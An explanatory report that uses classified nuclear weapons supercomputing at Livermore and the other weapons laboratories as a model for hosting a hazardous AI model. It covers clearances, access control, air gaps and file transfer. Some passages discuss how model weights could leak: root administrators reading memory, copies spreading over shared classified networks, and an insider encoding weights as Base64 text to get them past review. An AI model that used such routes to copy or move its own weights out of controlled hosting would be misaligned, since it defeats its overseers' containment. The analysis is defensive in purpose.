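# Classified nuclear weapons supercomputing as a model for hosting hazardous AI

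## What is stockpile stewardship, and why does it need secret supercomputers?

Stockpile stewardship is the United States program that keeps nuclear warheads safe and reliable without explosive testing. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, runs it. Three weapons laboratories do most of the science: Los Alamos and Sandia, in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore, in California. They have not exploded a nuclear device since 1992. Instead, they inspect weapons from the stockpile, run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, review the records of old tests, and use computer simulations. The simulations run on some of the fastest computers in the world, which only people with a security clearance and a need to know may use.

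For decades, nuclear weapons laboratories have had to let scientists work with information that must not leave the computer it is stored on. An AI model that could help someone cause mass harm would raise the same problem.

### Why testing stopped

Between 1945 and 1992 the United States carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests. Designers used computers throughout, but they could always settle a doubt with a test, so fairly simple calculations were good enough. The end of the Cold War removed much of the case for further testing. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty in 1991, and in October 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed a testing moratorium that Congress had passed. The last American test, code-named Divider, had taken place days earlier, in late September, according to *Sandia's heritage in Advanced Simulation and Computing* in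 Sandia Lab News. President Bill Clinton extended the moratorium and in 1996 signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. The Senate has never approved it, so the halt rests on policy more than on law.

The policy has looked less settled since late 2025, when President Donald Trump directed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Department of War does not test nuclear weapons, while the Department of Energy routinely tests them without nuclear explosions. Some people thought the order meant explosive tests and others thought it meant missile tests, and later statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not settle the question. *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities, no nuclear testing line item* (ExchangeMonitor, April 2026) gives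 some indication, reporting that the budget request for fiscal year 2027 has no line item for nuclear testing.

### What the laboratories have to establish

Stockpile stewardship requires knowing whether each type of warhead would stay inert in a fire, a crash or a fall, and whether it would explode with the intended force if a president ordered its use. The laboratories answer both questions every year in an assessment that goes to the President and Congress.

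The answers can change because warheads age. As plutonium decays, it leaves small amounts of helium, which gather into bubbles inside the metal and affect its strength and compressibility. By 2030 several weapons in the stockpile will have plutonium parts more than 50 years old, according to *25 Years of Accomplishments*, the Department of Energy's history of the computing program, and those parts may have to serve for another 20 or 30 years. Nobody designed them to serve that long, and the laboratories had little experience of old weapons because new models had typically replaced the major ones at the end of their planned lives. In 2006 JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government, reviewed several years of laboratory research on plutonium aging and found support for an initial claim that the parts would last long enough for extended service.

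Replacement parts create a different problem. Some of the original manufacturing processes are now too expensive, too dangerous or lost, so a refurbished warhead differs slightly from the version tested successfully in Nevada. Someone has to judge, without the nuclear test they could have requested before 1992, whether these small changes together make the weapon behave differently.

The work has also grown beyond maintaining old weapons. The Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification* describes seven simultaneous programs to modernize warheads, and the history of the computing program describes a move toward "fundamentally modified or new weapons". Designers have to rely more on simulation as designs depart further from anything in the test record.

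### The turn to simulation

Victor Reis, who ran the Department of Energy's weapons programs from 1993 to 1999, was among the first to argue that the country needed a formal substitute for testing. Congress provided for one in the defense authorization act for 1994. At a workshop that year, Reis told the laboratories that they had a "10-year window". If they could not simulate well enough by then, the country would need to resume testing, which would probably not be an option.

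Staffing was part of the reason for the deadline. Scientists come to trust a new code when it reproduces what happened in a real test, and the people best able to interpret the old test data were those who had taken part in the tests. The laboratories expected most of them to retire within about ten years. After that, few people would be able to interpret the test records well enough to check a new code against them.

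Reis and Gil Weigand, from Sandia, launched the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) in 1995. Now called Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASC), it still provides the codes and supercomputers for stewardship. According to the department's history, the idea of replacing underground tests with simulation and experiments "was not widely accepted" at the start, and it was far from certain that the combination would be enough.

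Stockpile stewardship needs enormous computers because damaged warheads must be simulated in three dimensions. A simulation divides an object into small cells and calculates what happens in each. A warhead in perfect condition is nearly symmetrical, so designers could often simulate just a two-dimensional slice. A crack, a patch of corrosion or a blow to one side breaks that symmetry, so they must simulate the whole object. With 1,000 cells along each edge, a slice has a million cells and a full block has a billion. Halving the width of the cells in three dimensions multiplies their number by eight, and the usual methods also require time steps half as long, so the work increases sixteenfold.

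The laboratories calculated that they would need about 100 teraflops, or 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second, to begin the move to three dimensions. Livermore's most powerful machine at the time could do 13.7 billion. ASCI had to raise computing power more than 7,000-fold in ten years, far faster than the chip industry was improving. It chose to wire together thousands of ordinary processors, though many specialists thought such a machine would be impossible to program well.

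The method produced a series of faster computers. ASCI Red, which Sandia and Intel brought into service in 1996, was the first computer to pass one teraflop. ASCI Purple reached the 100-teraflop goal in 2005, Roadrunner at Los Alamos passed 1,000 teraflops in 2008, and Sequoia and Sierra followed at Livermore in 2012 and 2018. Their successor at Livermore, El Capitan, was the fastest computer in the world when it entered the rankings in November 2024. It runs at 1.809 exaflops (1.809 million teraflops) on the standard benchmark, according to *Highlights* (2026), TOP500's summary of its twice-yearly list. China's LineShine overtook it in June 2026 at 2.198 exaflops and was still ahead in November, as Xinhua reported in *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

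ASC received $866 million for fiscal year 2026. The Department of Energy has asked for $910 million for 2027, which is about 3 percent of its request for nuclear weapons. A separate law added $115 million to speed up nuclear security work through AI.

The department says the effort has succeeded, since three-dimensional simulations now regularly replace the older kind in assessments and the stockpile has gone more than three decades without a test. The lack of tests is limited evidence of success, because it shows only that the laboratories have been willing to vouch for the warheads, not that they were right to. The laboratories check their judgment by comparing the codes with old test data and new non-nuclear experiments.

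### What a weapons code does

A weapons code is a program that simulates how a nuclear weapon, or a part of one, behaves. The analyst gives the code the shape, size and material of each part, including any flaw to be studied. The code also uses tables of physical data, such as how a metal responds to extreme pressure, how hot matter absorbs radiation, and how readily a neutron splits a nucleus. The simulation begins with a specified event, such as a normal firing signal or a truck fire.

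The program then moves forward in tiny time steps. At each step it calculates how the material in every cell pushes on its neighbors, how energy flows between cells and, when needed, how many nuclei split or fuse. It then updates the density, temperature and motion of every cell and repeats the process. This produces a history of the whole object, which analysts use to determine, for example, the energy of the explosion or how far a part can deteriorate before the weapon fails.

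Much of this is ordinary physics. From 1997 the program paid five universities to build large simulations as academic counterparts to the weapons codes, on open subjects such as solid rockets and turbine engines. So a weapons code must be secret mainly because it contains knowledge of which effects matter in a bomb, which approximations are safe, and what corrections make the calculation match real explosions, rather than because of its textbook equations. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Advanced Simulation and Computing*, the codes describe "what the nation knows about how nuclear weapons function." A foreign designer who obtained one could try out ideas on a computer, using a code that already draws on the experience of a thousand American tests.

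The input files are secret because they describe a real warhead exactly, which makes them a blueprint whatever program reads them. Some of the data tables are also sensitive because they cover materials and conditions that few people outside a weapons program have any reason to measure. The results can reveal how powerful a weapon is and where it is weak. They are also useful to someone without the code or the blueprint, because knowing whether an approach works saves years of trying it.

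### Restricted Data

American law puts nuclear weapons information in its own category, called Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines this as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has formally removed from the category. Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whereas most government secrets become secret only when an authorized official decides they should be. It also does not become public merely because years have passed.

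Restricted Data is a category, separate from the classification level, which reflects how much damage disclosure could do. The levels, in rising order, are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. A file has both a category and a level, so a document might be marked "Secret Restricted Data". Access depends on a clearance and on further limits, which can stop even cleared colleagues from sharing information with one another.

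If a simulation produces a new fact about weapon design, that fact is Restricted Data before any human has seen it. The laboratories therefore cannot run the calculation on an open machine and secure the sensitive results afterwards. They have to protect the whole computer, including its memory, storage and connections, for as long as it does this work. They hide what the machine holds and computes, but much about the hardware is public. Anyone can look up El Capitan's speed, and Lockwood's *El Capitan* lists the machine's 44,544 processors, their manufacturer and the layout of the network that joins them.

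### From secret data to hazardous models

An AI model is like a weapons code in that anyone who has the file can run it. The file contains the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that give the model its abilities. Copying it costs almost nothing, even though training the model may cost a fortune. A hazardous model is one whose weights or answers could help someone cause mass harm, for example by guiding the design of a dangerous pathogen. Such a model might also be very useful to medicine, which is the reason to host it rather than delete it.

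The comparison with the weapons laboratories works best for a non-agentic scientific model, which is built to answer questions and make predictions rather than to pursue goals or act in the world. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed such a system, called "Scientist AI", which would develop theories to explain data and use them to answer questions, stating how uncertain it was. They offered it as a safer alternative to AI agents, arguing that a system with no goals of its own has no reason to deceive people or escape their control.

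Like a weapons code, such a model would not try to break out of a secure computer. But people who use a weapons code already know a great deal about bombs, and they use it to answer a narrow set of questions. A chemist or biologist could get dangerous knowledge from a general scientific model that neither the user nor the host had before, and could leave with it memorized. Los Alamos has already put OpenAI models on one of its classified supercomputers, but it did so to help with secret work, not to confine the models. The weapons program isolates a machine to protect the data on it, and it is unclear whether the same arrangement would suit a model that is itself dangerous.

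## Who may use a weapons supercomputer, and what may each user see?

Everyone with an account on El Capitan has a Q clearance, which means the government has judged them trustworthy enough for nuclear secrets. Someone closer to their work has also judged that they need particular information to do it. Getting the clearance takes months, while the need-to-know decision can take minutes but comes up again with every new file.

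### From job offer to clearance

A physicist who accepts a job in a design group at Livermore needs a Q clearance because it covers Restricted Data at every level. The lower L clearance covers much less, and a Top Secret clearance from another agency does not by itself give access to Restricted Data. She must be a US citizen and at least 18 years old, and the laboratory must justify its request for her clearance. The Department of Energy's *Personnel Security* (2022) prohibits requests made merely to build up a pool of cleared employees or to prepare for classified work that nobody has specified yet.

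The applicant takes a drug test, gives her fingerprints and fills in Standard Form 86, a questionnaire about her homes, jobs, arrests, foreign contacts, finances, and drug and alcohol use. Investigators then check her records and may interview her, her neighbors and her co-workers, according to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Security*. Most investigators work for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs background checks for much of the government. A trained federal employee of the Department of Energy must decide whether to grant the clearance, not staff of the contractors that run the laboratories.

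If the investigation raises no concern under the national guidelines, the official must approve the applicant. Otherwise the official can send her written questions, ask for a financial statement or, with her consent, arrange a psychiatric evaluation. Marijuana counts as an illegal drug even where state law allows it, but bankruptcy or past therapy does not automatically disqualify an applicant. If she cannot settle a concern, she can argue her case before an administrative judge and then an appeal panel.

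Getting a Q clearance probably takes five to eight months, though the published figures measure different things. A Q requires the same grade of investigation as a Top Secret clearance. The Department of Energy took 144 to 174 days to process new Top Secret cases in fiscal year 2024, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruiting site for cleared workers. The government-wide average was 205 days in the last quarter of 2025, according to the *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform. Both figures exclude the slowest 10 percent of cases. A 2026 figure for defense contractors that includes the slowest cases is 243 days.

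For those contractors, the slowest part is now the decision that follows the investigation. The decision takes 126 of the 243 days and the investigation takes 97, ClearanceJobs reported. About 80 percent of people going through vetting across the government start work before the process ends, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. At a weapons laboratory, with few exceptions, they can do only unclassified work until the clearance arrives.

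A physicist who is not a US citizen would normally stay on the open side. The department can grant a non-citizen limited access to classified information, but only for rare skills that it urgently needs and cannot find in a qualified citizen, and never beyond what the United States could release to that person's country. Access to nuclear weapon data also requires a formal agreement between the two governments. The open side still offers substantial computing power, including Tuolumne at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a smaller machine of the same design as El Capitan. Livermore divided its open side into a Collaboration Zone, which admits even citizens of countries that the government considers sensitive, and a Restricted Zone, which requires special approval.

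### Watching people who already have a clearance

Cleared employees used to undergo a new investigation every few years. The government has largely replaced this with continuous vetting, in which computers check government and commercial records at any time and alert security staff to possible problems. Staff must confirm that the information is accurate and concerns the right person before acting on it.

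The physicist must still complete a new Standard Form 86 every five years until the department adopts the full version of the new system, Trusted Workforce 2.0. The Performance Accountability Council expects the government's national security workforce to move to the full version in fiscal year 2028. The Department of Energy was still conducting reinvestigations in early 2025, when those at the Top Secret level took an average of 239 days, according to ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025).

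Continuous vetting finds problems faster than the government resolves them. According to the Performance Accountability Council, the number of alerts awaiting further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of fiscal year 2026. ClearanceJobs reported complaints from contractors that nobody can tell them how long such cases will take and that some of the people concerned are still working in trusted positions. The checks are also better suited to finding an arrest or a large debt than to detecting that someone has opened an unusual number of files.

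When the physicist leaves or no longer needs classified information, her office has three working days to report it. The security office then has another three to withdraw her clearance.

### The first login

Once the physicist has her clearance, the laboratory briefs her on her duties and she signs a nondisclosure agreement, which the Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026) requires before she sees anything classified. Nobody gets access to classified information because of a clearance or a position alone. Even members of Congress, who need no background investigation, may see only what they need to know.

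The Department of Energy's *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2026) defines need to know as a determination that a person requires specific classified information "to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized government function." Someone must therefore decide whether that person needs that particular information. A designer's curiosity is not enough, nor is a general expectation that the information would make her a better designer.

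Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *New Account Setup* describes how a laboratory user gets access to a classified computer. She first applies for authorization to use classified computers, under a plan for her part of the laboratory. The laboratory manages these authorizations yearly. After approval, she asks the computing center for an account on a particular system, then goes to the computing help desk in person to set her first password. Users at other sites receive their first passwords by mail.

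Other people have to vouch for her need. For one part of the process, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's older *ENTRUST form* (2005) had a sponsor certify that a named person needed a digital certificate for official work. The certificate identified the user and helped restrict classified data to people with a need to know. On the laboratory's *SecureNet Classified Guest Account Request Form*, applicants for an account at another weapons site gave their citizenship, a manager's signature and the name of someone at that site who could authorize the visit. They also stated which special categories of weapon data they could see, but they could answer "don't know", so somebody else had to check.

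Many Livermore users log in with a PIN and a one-time code from a small electronic token, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Access Prerequisites*. A stolen password is therefore not enough to get into their accounts. A physicist also needs a workstation connected to the secure network, and Livermore provides shared offices for people who do not have one at their desks.

### The Sigma categories

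Access to some weapons information requires more than a clearance and an ordinary need to know. The Department of Energy puts this information into compartments called Sigma categories. The department revised the system on August 5, 2026, and three categories are now in force.

Sigma 14 covers weaknesses that would let someone set off an American weapon without authorization or stop the United States from using it. Sigma 15 covers the design of the devices that prevent unauthorized use. Sigma 20 covers certain "crude, simple, or innovative" designs for improvised nuclear devices, and ways of making them. These compartments mainly protect knowledge that would help a thief, a saboteur or a small group. Much of what a weapons designer uses every day falls outside them.

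Until August there was a fourth category, Sigma 18, which covered complete weapon designs and weapon design codes and so matters more for supercomputing. The Department of Energy created it in 2011, in the same order that abolished Sigmas 1 to 5 and 9 to 13. Older references that list Sigma 18 as current, including a 2020 Department of Defense handbook, are now out of date.

The codes are still Restricted Data after the end of Sigma 18, and a Q clearance alone is not enough to use them, because users must also show a need for the specific code. But the department no longer gives the codes their own category, and it did not explain why in its order. It now protects its nearest equivalent to AI model weights through ordinary need to know, which depends heavily on how well the rule is applied at each laboratory and on each network.

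The department applies need to know twice for Sigmas 14 and 15. The physicist would first have to show a general need for the category and get approval from a coordinator at her site. Even then, the Department of Energy's *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026) would require her to have a specific reason for each document she read or conversation she joined. Paper documents carry distinctive cover sheets, and only people with the right authorization may know the combination to a safe that holds them.

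A computer network may hold nuclear weapon data only if its controls limit each piece to people with the right clearance, any necessary Sigma authorization and a need to know it.

### Groups, permissions and access lists

Livermore's supercomputers control what each user may see mostly through file permissions, a fairly old and simple mechanism. The machines run Linux, a Unix-like operating system in which every file has an owner and belongs to a group of users. The owner can decide separately whether they, the group and everyone else with an account may read the file, change it or, if it is a program, run it.

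Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory discourages users from giving everyone on the system access to a file. According to the laboratory, a user who wants to do this must submit a request, and an associate director must approve it.

Unix separates permission to run a program from permission to read it, so it can let someone use a compiled code without letting them copy it. Similarly, an AI company can let customers query a model while keeping the weights on its own computers.

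Group permissions are clumsy when one person needs access to one file. An access control list solves this by attaching to the file a list of people and groups, with the permissions each has. The three weapons laboratories planned to use such lists from the early days of ASCI, when they expected designers at one laboratory to run simulations on another's machine. *Some Early Experiences with DCE/DFS and HPSS at Sandia National Laboratories/NM* (Jennings, Machin and colleagues, 1996) describes the system. Each laboratory would check the identity of its own staff, and the other two would accept the result but still control access to their own files. For example, a Los Alamos scientist with a Sandia account would log in at Los Alamos, and Sandia's lists would determine what he could open at Sandia. When the paper appeared, Sandia had the system running on its open network and was still setting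 it up on the classified one.

The weapons program later extended the idea to its factories. *Y-12 program supports stockpile readiness* (2008), from the Y-12 National Security Complex, the uranium plant in Tennessee, described a new Enterprise Secure Network that would connect every weapons site and let people use one set of login credentials at all of them. Access to a computer at another site would still depend on need to know. A shared login spares people from keeping track of many passwords, but it also makes each identity more valuable to steal, so the local access lists matter more.

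### Two designers and one file

Suppose the new physicist works on the W87 warhead and a colleague in the next office works on the W80. Both have Q clearances and accounts on El Capitan. A third designer has saved an input file that describes a W87 with a cracked part, and the file is assigned to the W87 team's group. The designer who saved it can read and change it, other members of the group can only read it, and everyone else has no access.

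When a physicist tries to open a file, the operating system checks whether she owns it and, if not, whether she belongs to the file's group. She is in the group but isn't the owner, so she can read the file but can't save changes to it. Her colleague is neither the owner nor in the group, so he gets an error message. The system only compares his account with a list that somebody wrote, and doesn't assess his loyalty or his need to know.

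A month later the W87 team asks him to check a calculation. He now needs the file, so the person in charge of the group adds him as a member, which lets him open it. Membership may also give him access to hundreds of other W87 files that he does not need. An access control list can avoid this by giving him access to just the one file. Either way, someone has to remember to remove his access when he has finished, because the computer will keep allowing it until they do.

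Suppose the file also describes the devices that keep the W87 from exploding without authorization, and that this part is Sigma 15. The physicist should then lose access too, even though she is on the W87 team, unless she has Sigma 15 authorization and a reason to see this part. The owner would have to remove those details or move the file to a smaller group.

None of this controls what people do after opening a file. The physicist could describe it to her colleague over lunch, or copy it somewhere less secure, as Wen Ho Lee of Los Alamos did with weapons codes in the 1990s.

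The method also works only if different secrets are in different files. The laboratories can separate W87 files from W80 files because people created them separately. An AI model's knowledge is spread through its weights, and nobody can yet reliably divide them into one part for virologists and another for chemists. File permissions could control who uses the model, but they could not limit each user to the knowledge their work requires.

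### The people who run the machine

Some of the people who keep a supercomputer running never work with its data. The department forbids sites to request clearances for such workers merely to avoid escorting them, so an electrician without a clearance may work in a secure area if an escort stays with them. A site manager can require a clearance if escorts would be impractical or too expensive and there is no other reasonable way to prevent the worker from accidentally seeing classified information.

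There is less room for exceptions for people who work on the computers themselves. A Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory job advertisement, *Classified Desktop Operations Technician*, asked for an active Q or Top Secret clearance even to look after classified desktop machines. A vendor whose contract involves classified information needs a facility clearance and a government finding that any foreign ownership, control or influence is acceptable. An engineer from Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which built El Capitan, would still need a personal clearance and a need to know before handling classified data on it.

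System administrators are the hardest users to restrict. They install software, repair storage and recover lost files, so they need an account that bypasses ordinary permissions, called root on Unix. Someone with full root access can open both the W87 file and the W80 file, and so can see more than either designer, though perhaps without understanding the contents. They can also change who else may open the files and add people to groups.

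Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory requires a separate request for administrator access. According to a copy of the request form, a supervisor must certify that the administrator has the right clearance and a valid business need. On the secure side, a computer must generate the password, and the administrator must change it every six months unless it is linked to a login token. Administrators who misuse the account can face disciplinary action.

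Root access is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of need to know. The official definition includes people who "assist in" government work, so administrators have a reasonable claim to meet it. But the department also requires a need for the specific information, and an administrator fixing a storage system does not need to know how a warhead works. The laboratories can limit the number of administrators and log their actions, but someone with full control of a computer may be able to alter the logs on it, so a second person has to keep a copy elsewhere.

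Encryption helps protect stored files, because an administrator without the key sees only scrambled data. It helps less during a simulation, because an ordinary computer has to decrypt the data before it can calculate with them, and an administrator with root access can usually read a running program's memory. Hosting a hazardous AI model would pose the same problem, since the model's weights have to be in memory whenever it runs. On a conventional machine, administrators could copy the whole model even if scientists could only ask it questions.

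## How is the machine cut off, and how do files get in and out?

El Capitan has no connection to the internet, but its users need software updates, experimental data and reference tables from outside, and sometimes need to take out unclassified results. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) publishes manuals on how it handles transfers in both directions, whereas Los Alamos and Sandia keep most information about their supercomputers behind a login. An unclassified file usually reaches Livermore's secure side within 15 minutes. A file going the other way needs two people to review it and someone to carry it across on tape.

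### Open and secure zones

Livermore's open side has two zones. The Collaboration Zone contains most of the machines, and a user with a password token can reach most of those from the public internet. The Restricted Zone has smaller machines, and off-site users must first connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts their traffic. Of the two, only the Restricted Zone may hold certain sensitive but unclassified information, such as data on naval reactors and some details of nuclear facilities.

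All the open machines used to sit on the laboratory's general network. LLNL told users in a bulletin that new collaborations required a different arrangement, and it took every open machine offline for a day to set up a Restricted Zone and a more open Collaboration Zone. According to LLNL's *Accessing the Collaboration and Restricted Zones*, users can log in to a Collaboration Zone machine from a Restricted Zone machine, but not the reverse. An intruder in the Collaboration Zone therefore has no direct path to the more sensitive Restricted Zone. The rule does less to stop leaks, because Restricted Zone users can write to a software directory that both zones share.

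The boundary around classified work is much stricter. El Capitan belongs to the Secure Computing Facility, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes as "physically isolated" from the open side. The facility is allowed to hold information up to Secret Restricted Data, including Sigma 15 and the former Sigma 18, so anything Top Secret has to go elsewhere. A separate classified network, iSNSI, holds ordinary government information classified as Secret but not as Restricted Data. It has its own supercomputer, Pinot, and its own accounts.

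### What the air gap leaves connected

Journalists often describe weapons supercomputers as air-gapped, as Data Center Dynamics did with Sierra in 2019. In weapons computing, an air gap means that no two-way connection joins the secure network to the internet, not that no cable leaves the building. Classified links join the secure sites to one another, so a cleared designer at Los Alamos can log in to El Capitan without leaving New Mexico.

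*Remote Computing Enablement and You* (Heer, 2020) described two classified networks that carry this traffic. NNSA's information office manages one, which handles logins, web pages and graphics from running simulations. The computing centers at the three weapons laboratories manage the other, called DisCom, which moves large files among the laboratories. Encryptors scramble the data before it leaves a site and unscramble it at the other end, so a person who tapped the cable in between could not read it.

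Todd Heer led Livermore's part in a project that began in 2019 and aimed to make working from another laboratory as much like working on site as possible. Users' most common concern was slow connections. Many also disliked gateways, the extra machines they had to log in to before reaching the one they wanted. By December 2020 the project had removed the gateway on Los Alamos's classified network. Removing a gateway can also remove a security checkpoint, though users still have to prove their identity at the machine they want to use.

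*Remote Computing Enablement* (Heer, Santos and colleagues) later gave the speed of the classified DisCom link as 100 gigabits a second. It also proposed shared storage for the three laboratories, so that a file would appear at every site without users having to transfer it. Classified computing is also becoming more connected in other ways. LLNL (2026) reported the launch of a central classified computing environment for the weapons sites, with Livermore as its main data center, and NNSA (2026) announced a classified cloud set up with Amazon Web Services.

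The weapons program therefore isolates a national network of cleared users rather than a single machine. This suits the program, because the people who need El Capitan work in several states, but it would be a weaker arrangement for a hazardous AI model. At DisCom's full speed, a two-terabyte model could travel from Livermore to Los Alamos in under three minutes, and Los Alamos would then have a complete copy to guard. A host that wanted only one copy would have to keep the machine off the shared network, or let people at other sites send questions to the model but not fetch its files.

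### Getting a file in

Suppose the physicist on the W87 team wants to use an open-source mathematics library on El Capitan. The transfer service requires accounts on both sides, which she already has, and approval from the computer coordinator for her part of the laboratory. Any user can get this approval, and it does not expire, according to LLNL's manual for the service.

She downloads the library to an open machine and packs it into a single archive, because the service cannot handle folders. She then logs in to a transfer server and copies the archive into a directory named TO. She must connect from a computer on the laboratory's site. A VPN from home does not meet this requirement, but she could log in remotely to an on-site computer and connect from there.

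The service scans the TO directories regularly and queues her archive within five minutes. Batches of files cross the one-way link in order of arrival, and the archive typically appears in a directory named FROM on the secure side in 10 to 15 minutes. She logs in to the secure transfer server and copies the archive to wherever she needs it. After several days, the service deletes anything she has left there.

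A one-way link carries data only from the open side to the secure side. It commonly uses an optical fiber with a transmitter at the open end and only a receiver at the secure end. No software change can reverse the flow, because the secure end has no equipment for sending light back. On an ordinary network, the receiving computer returns short messages to confirm what has arrived. A one-way link can't carry these messages, which probably explains why the physicist gets no notice that her archive has crossed, although people who send files in by tape do get an email.

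Although the link keeps secrets from leaving, malicious software can still get in through it. LLNL makes each user responsible for guarding against viruses and making sure that a file contains what it should. A malicious program could not send anything back through the link, but it could delete files or quietly change the numbers in a simulation.

In the early 2000s, operators wrote every incoming file to tape and loaded it on the secure side, according to LLNL's *File Interchange Service (FIS) Manual*. Files could not exceed two gigabytes, and two people had to perform and witness each transfer. Usually only one operator worked at weekends, so a user in a hurry could walk over to the computer building and serve as the second person. The one-way link runs without an operator. LLNL limited each file to 10 gigabytes when it made this link the standard route. It now sets no limit on a single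 file, although the whole one-way service has a capacity of one terabyte.

### Getting a file out

Most users cannot send anything from the secure side to the open side. To do so, the physicist must say what kinds of files she intends to send and get approval from the head of her division or department. She must renew this approval every year, or the computing center closes the account.

Suppose she has written a faster method for solving a standard equation, tested it on El Capitan, and wants to publish how long each run took. She puts a text file of timings in her TO directory on the secure transfer server. Nothing happens to it until she contacts a derivative classifier, a trained employee with the authority to judge whether a file is classified. Under LLNL's instructions for reviewers, each user has a pool of classifiers who can understand the user's work. Nobody outside the pool may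 review her files, so she cannot look elsewhere for a more lenient classifier. A classifier's access to the pool's files expires on a set date.

The classifier moves the file to an area the physicist cannot reach, so she cannot change it once the review has begun. He then reads a copy in a text editor on another secure computer. A second classifier must confirm his judgment, either from a separate copy or by looking at his screen. If they decide the file is classified, the first classifier marks it as failed, and the review software deletes it and overwrites the space it occupied. If they agree it is unclassified, he marks it as passed, and the protected version goes out rather than the copy he read.

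LLNL has no electronic link for the last step. An operator writes the file to tape and carries it to a server on the open side, where the physicist can collect her timings. This takes one to two hours after the review. Finding two classifiers and having them read the file takes additional time, which could easily be the longest part of the wait.

Only text files can go out this way. The classifiers must reject any binary file (one that people cannot read directly, such as a compiled program). Images and movies go through a separate process with its own reviewers. The restriction makes sense because a classifier can look at every character in a text file but can't check what a binary file contains just by reading it.

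Text can still be hard to judge. A column of numbers might be a program's running times or the pressures inside a warhead, and a classifier who did not know the calculation might be unable to tell which. LLNL lets departments require both a general review and a review by someone who knows the subject. The computing center does this with data about its own systems. An administrator who understands the system reviews the file first, and a second classifier then does a routine check. A second reviewer is good at catching what the first overlooked, but is less help if neither knows that a particular number is sensitive.

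### Two terabytes in each direction

LLNL designed these rules for codes and results, but they can also apply to an AI model. A model with a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, takes up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

The model's weights are twice the capacity of the one-way service. An engineer could split them into several parts and clear each part away before sending the next. The tape service can hold three terabytes, so it could take the whole model at once. LLNL recommends tape for very large one-time transfers into the secure side and says they generally take up to four hours, though a file this size might take longer. With either method, the model could probably be on the secure side within a day or two.

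The model could not come out by the same service, because a weights file is binary and the classifiers would have to reject it. An insider might try to get around the rule by converting the weights to text. One common method, Base64, turns every three bytes into four characters, so the model would grow to about 2.7 terabytes and still be small enough for the tape service. But no one could understand the text, which would run to almost 900 million pages at 3,000 characters a page, so the classifiers would have no grounds for calling it unclassified. The ban on binary files therefore matters less than the requirement that two people understand what they are releasing.

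The same review would work much less well on the model's answers. Instructions for making a virus more dangerous might fill only a few pages of plain text, and a reviewer trained to recognize nuclear secrets would have no particular reason to stop them. A host would need reviewers who knew the biology, and waiting for them could make the model much less useful.

Transferring files in has a different weakness, because the transfer service copies a file and leaves the original on the open side. This is harmless for an open-source library, and most weapons data are created on the secure side anyway. But a model trained on a company's ordinary computers would still be there after the transfer, along with any backups. Putting a copy on a classified machine would achieve little unless the company destroyed its own copies or guarded them just as well. The alternative would be to train the model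 on the secure side from the start, which would take far more secure computing power than running it.

### From open science to secret work

A new weapons supercomputer normally starts on the open side. It holds no secrets when it arrives, so the manufacturer's engineers and scientists without clearances can help find its faults. After a few months or a year, the laboratory moves it to the secure side.

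Sequoia arrived at Livermore in early 2012 and completed its move to classified work in April 2013, according to R&D World's *NNSA Sequoia Supercomputer Transitions to Classified Work* (2013). In between, Los Alamos researchers used it to simulate turbulence, and Sandia scientists used it to study the metal tantalum. A Livermore team ran a simulation of laser fusion on all 1,572,864 of its processor cores, and another group modeled the electrical signals in a human heart. This research also let NNSA and IBM, which built the machine, fix bugs before the classified calculations began. The heart project then continued on Vulcan, a smaller unclassified machine of the same design.

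Sierra also ran open research before moving to classified work. Neely's *Sierra* (2019) describes open projects on earthquakes, cancer biology and the lifetime of the neutron. The machine went into classified production in early 2019, and open users kept a smaller companion called Lassen. HPCwire's *LLNL's Lassen Supercomputer Leaps to No. 10 on TOP500 List* (2019) gives benchmark speeds of 94.6 petaflops for Sierra and 18.2 for Lassen, about a fifth as fast.

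*El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) lists the conditions NNSA's computing program set for El Capitan's move. The manufacturer had to finish its tests, and at least three of the program's unclassified codes had to run on the machine. One of these codes, Ares, ran a fluid-mixing simulation with 97.5 billion cells four times as fast as on Sierra, using half as many nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine). The first users had access through the Collaboration Zone in 2024, and LLNL formally accepted the machine that October. Before it went secret, El Capitan also ran a tsunami warning system that won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading supercomputing award, according to LLNL (2026).

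The machine's move to the secure side began on March 17, 2025. LLNL (2025) warned users that its main file system would start empty there. A small group of early users would then check that everything still worked, and regular production was planned for September. Los Alamos has similarly moved Venado, the machine on which it runs OpenAI models.

An AI host could follow part of this sequence by setting up the computer on the open side, running a harmless model on it and letting outside engineers fix any faults. It could not give the hazardous model an open trial period, because the model would be dangerous as soon as it was trained. The laboratories can hold an open trial because a supercomputer becomes sensitive only when someone loads secret data, and they can choose when to do that.

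### Scrapping a classified machine

A supercomputer usually serves for less than a decade. LLNL had retired Sierra by mid-October 2025, and LLNL (2025) told users to move their data before the computing center shut down its file systems on November 3. Pleasanton Weekly's *What's cooking at the Livermore Lab* (2025) reported that the laboratory announced the retirement to the public on November 6.

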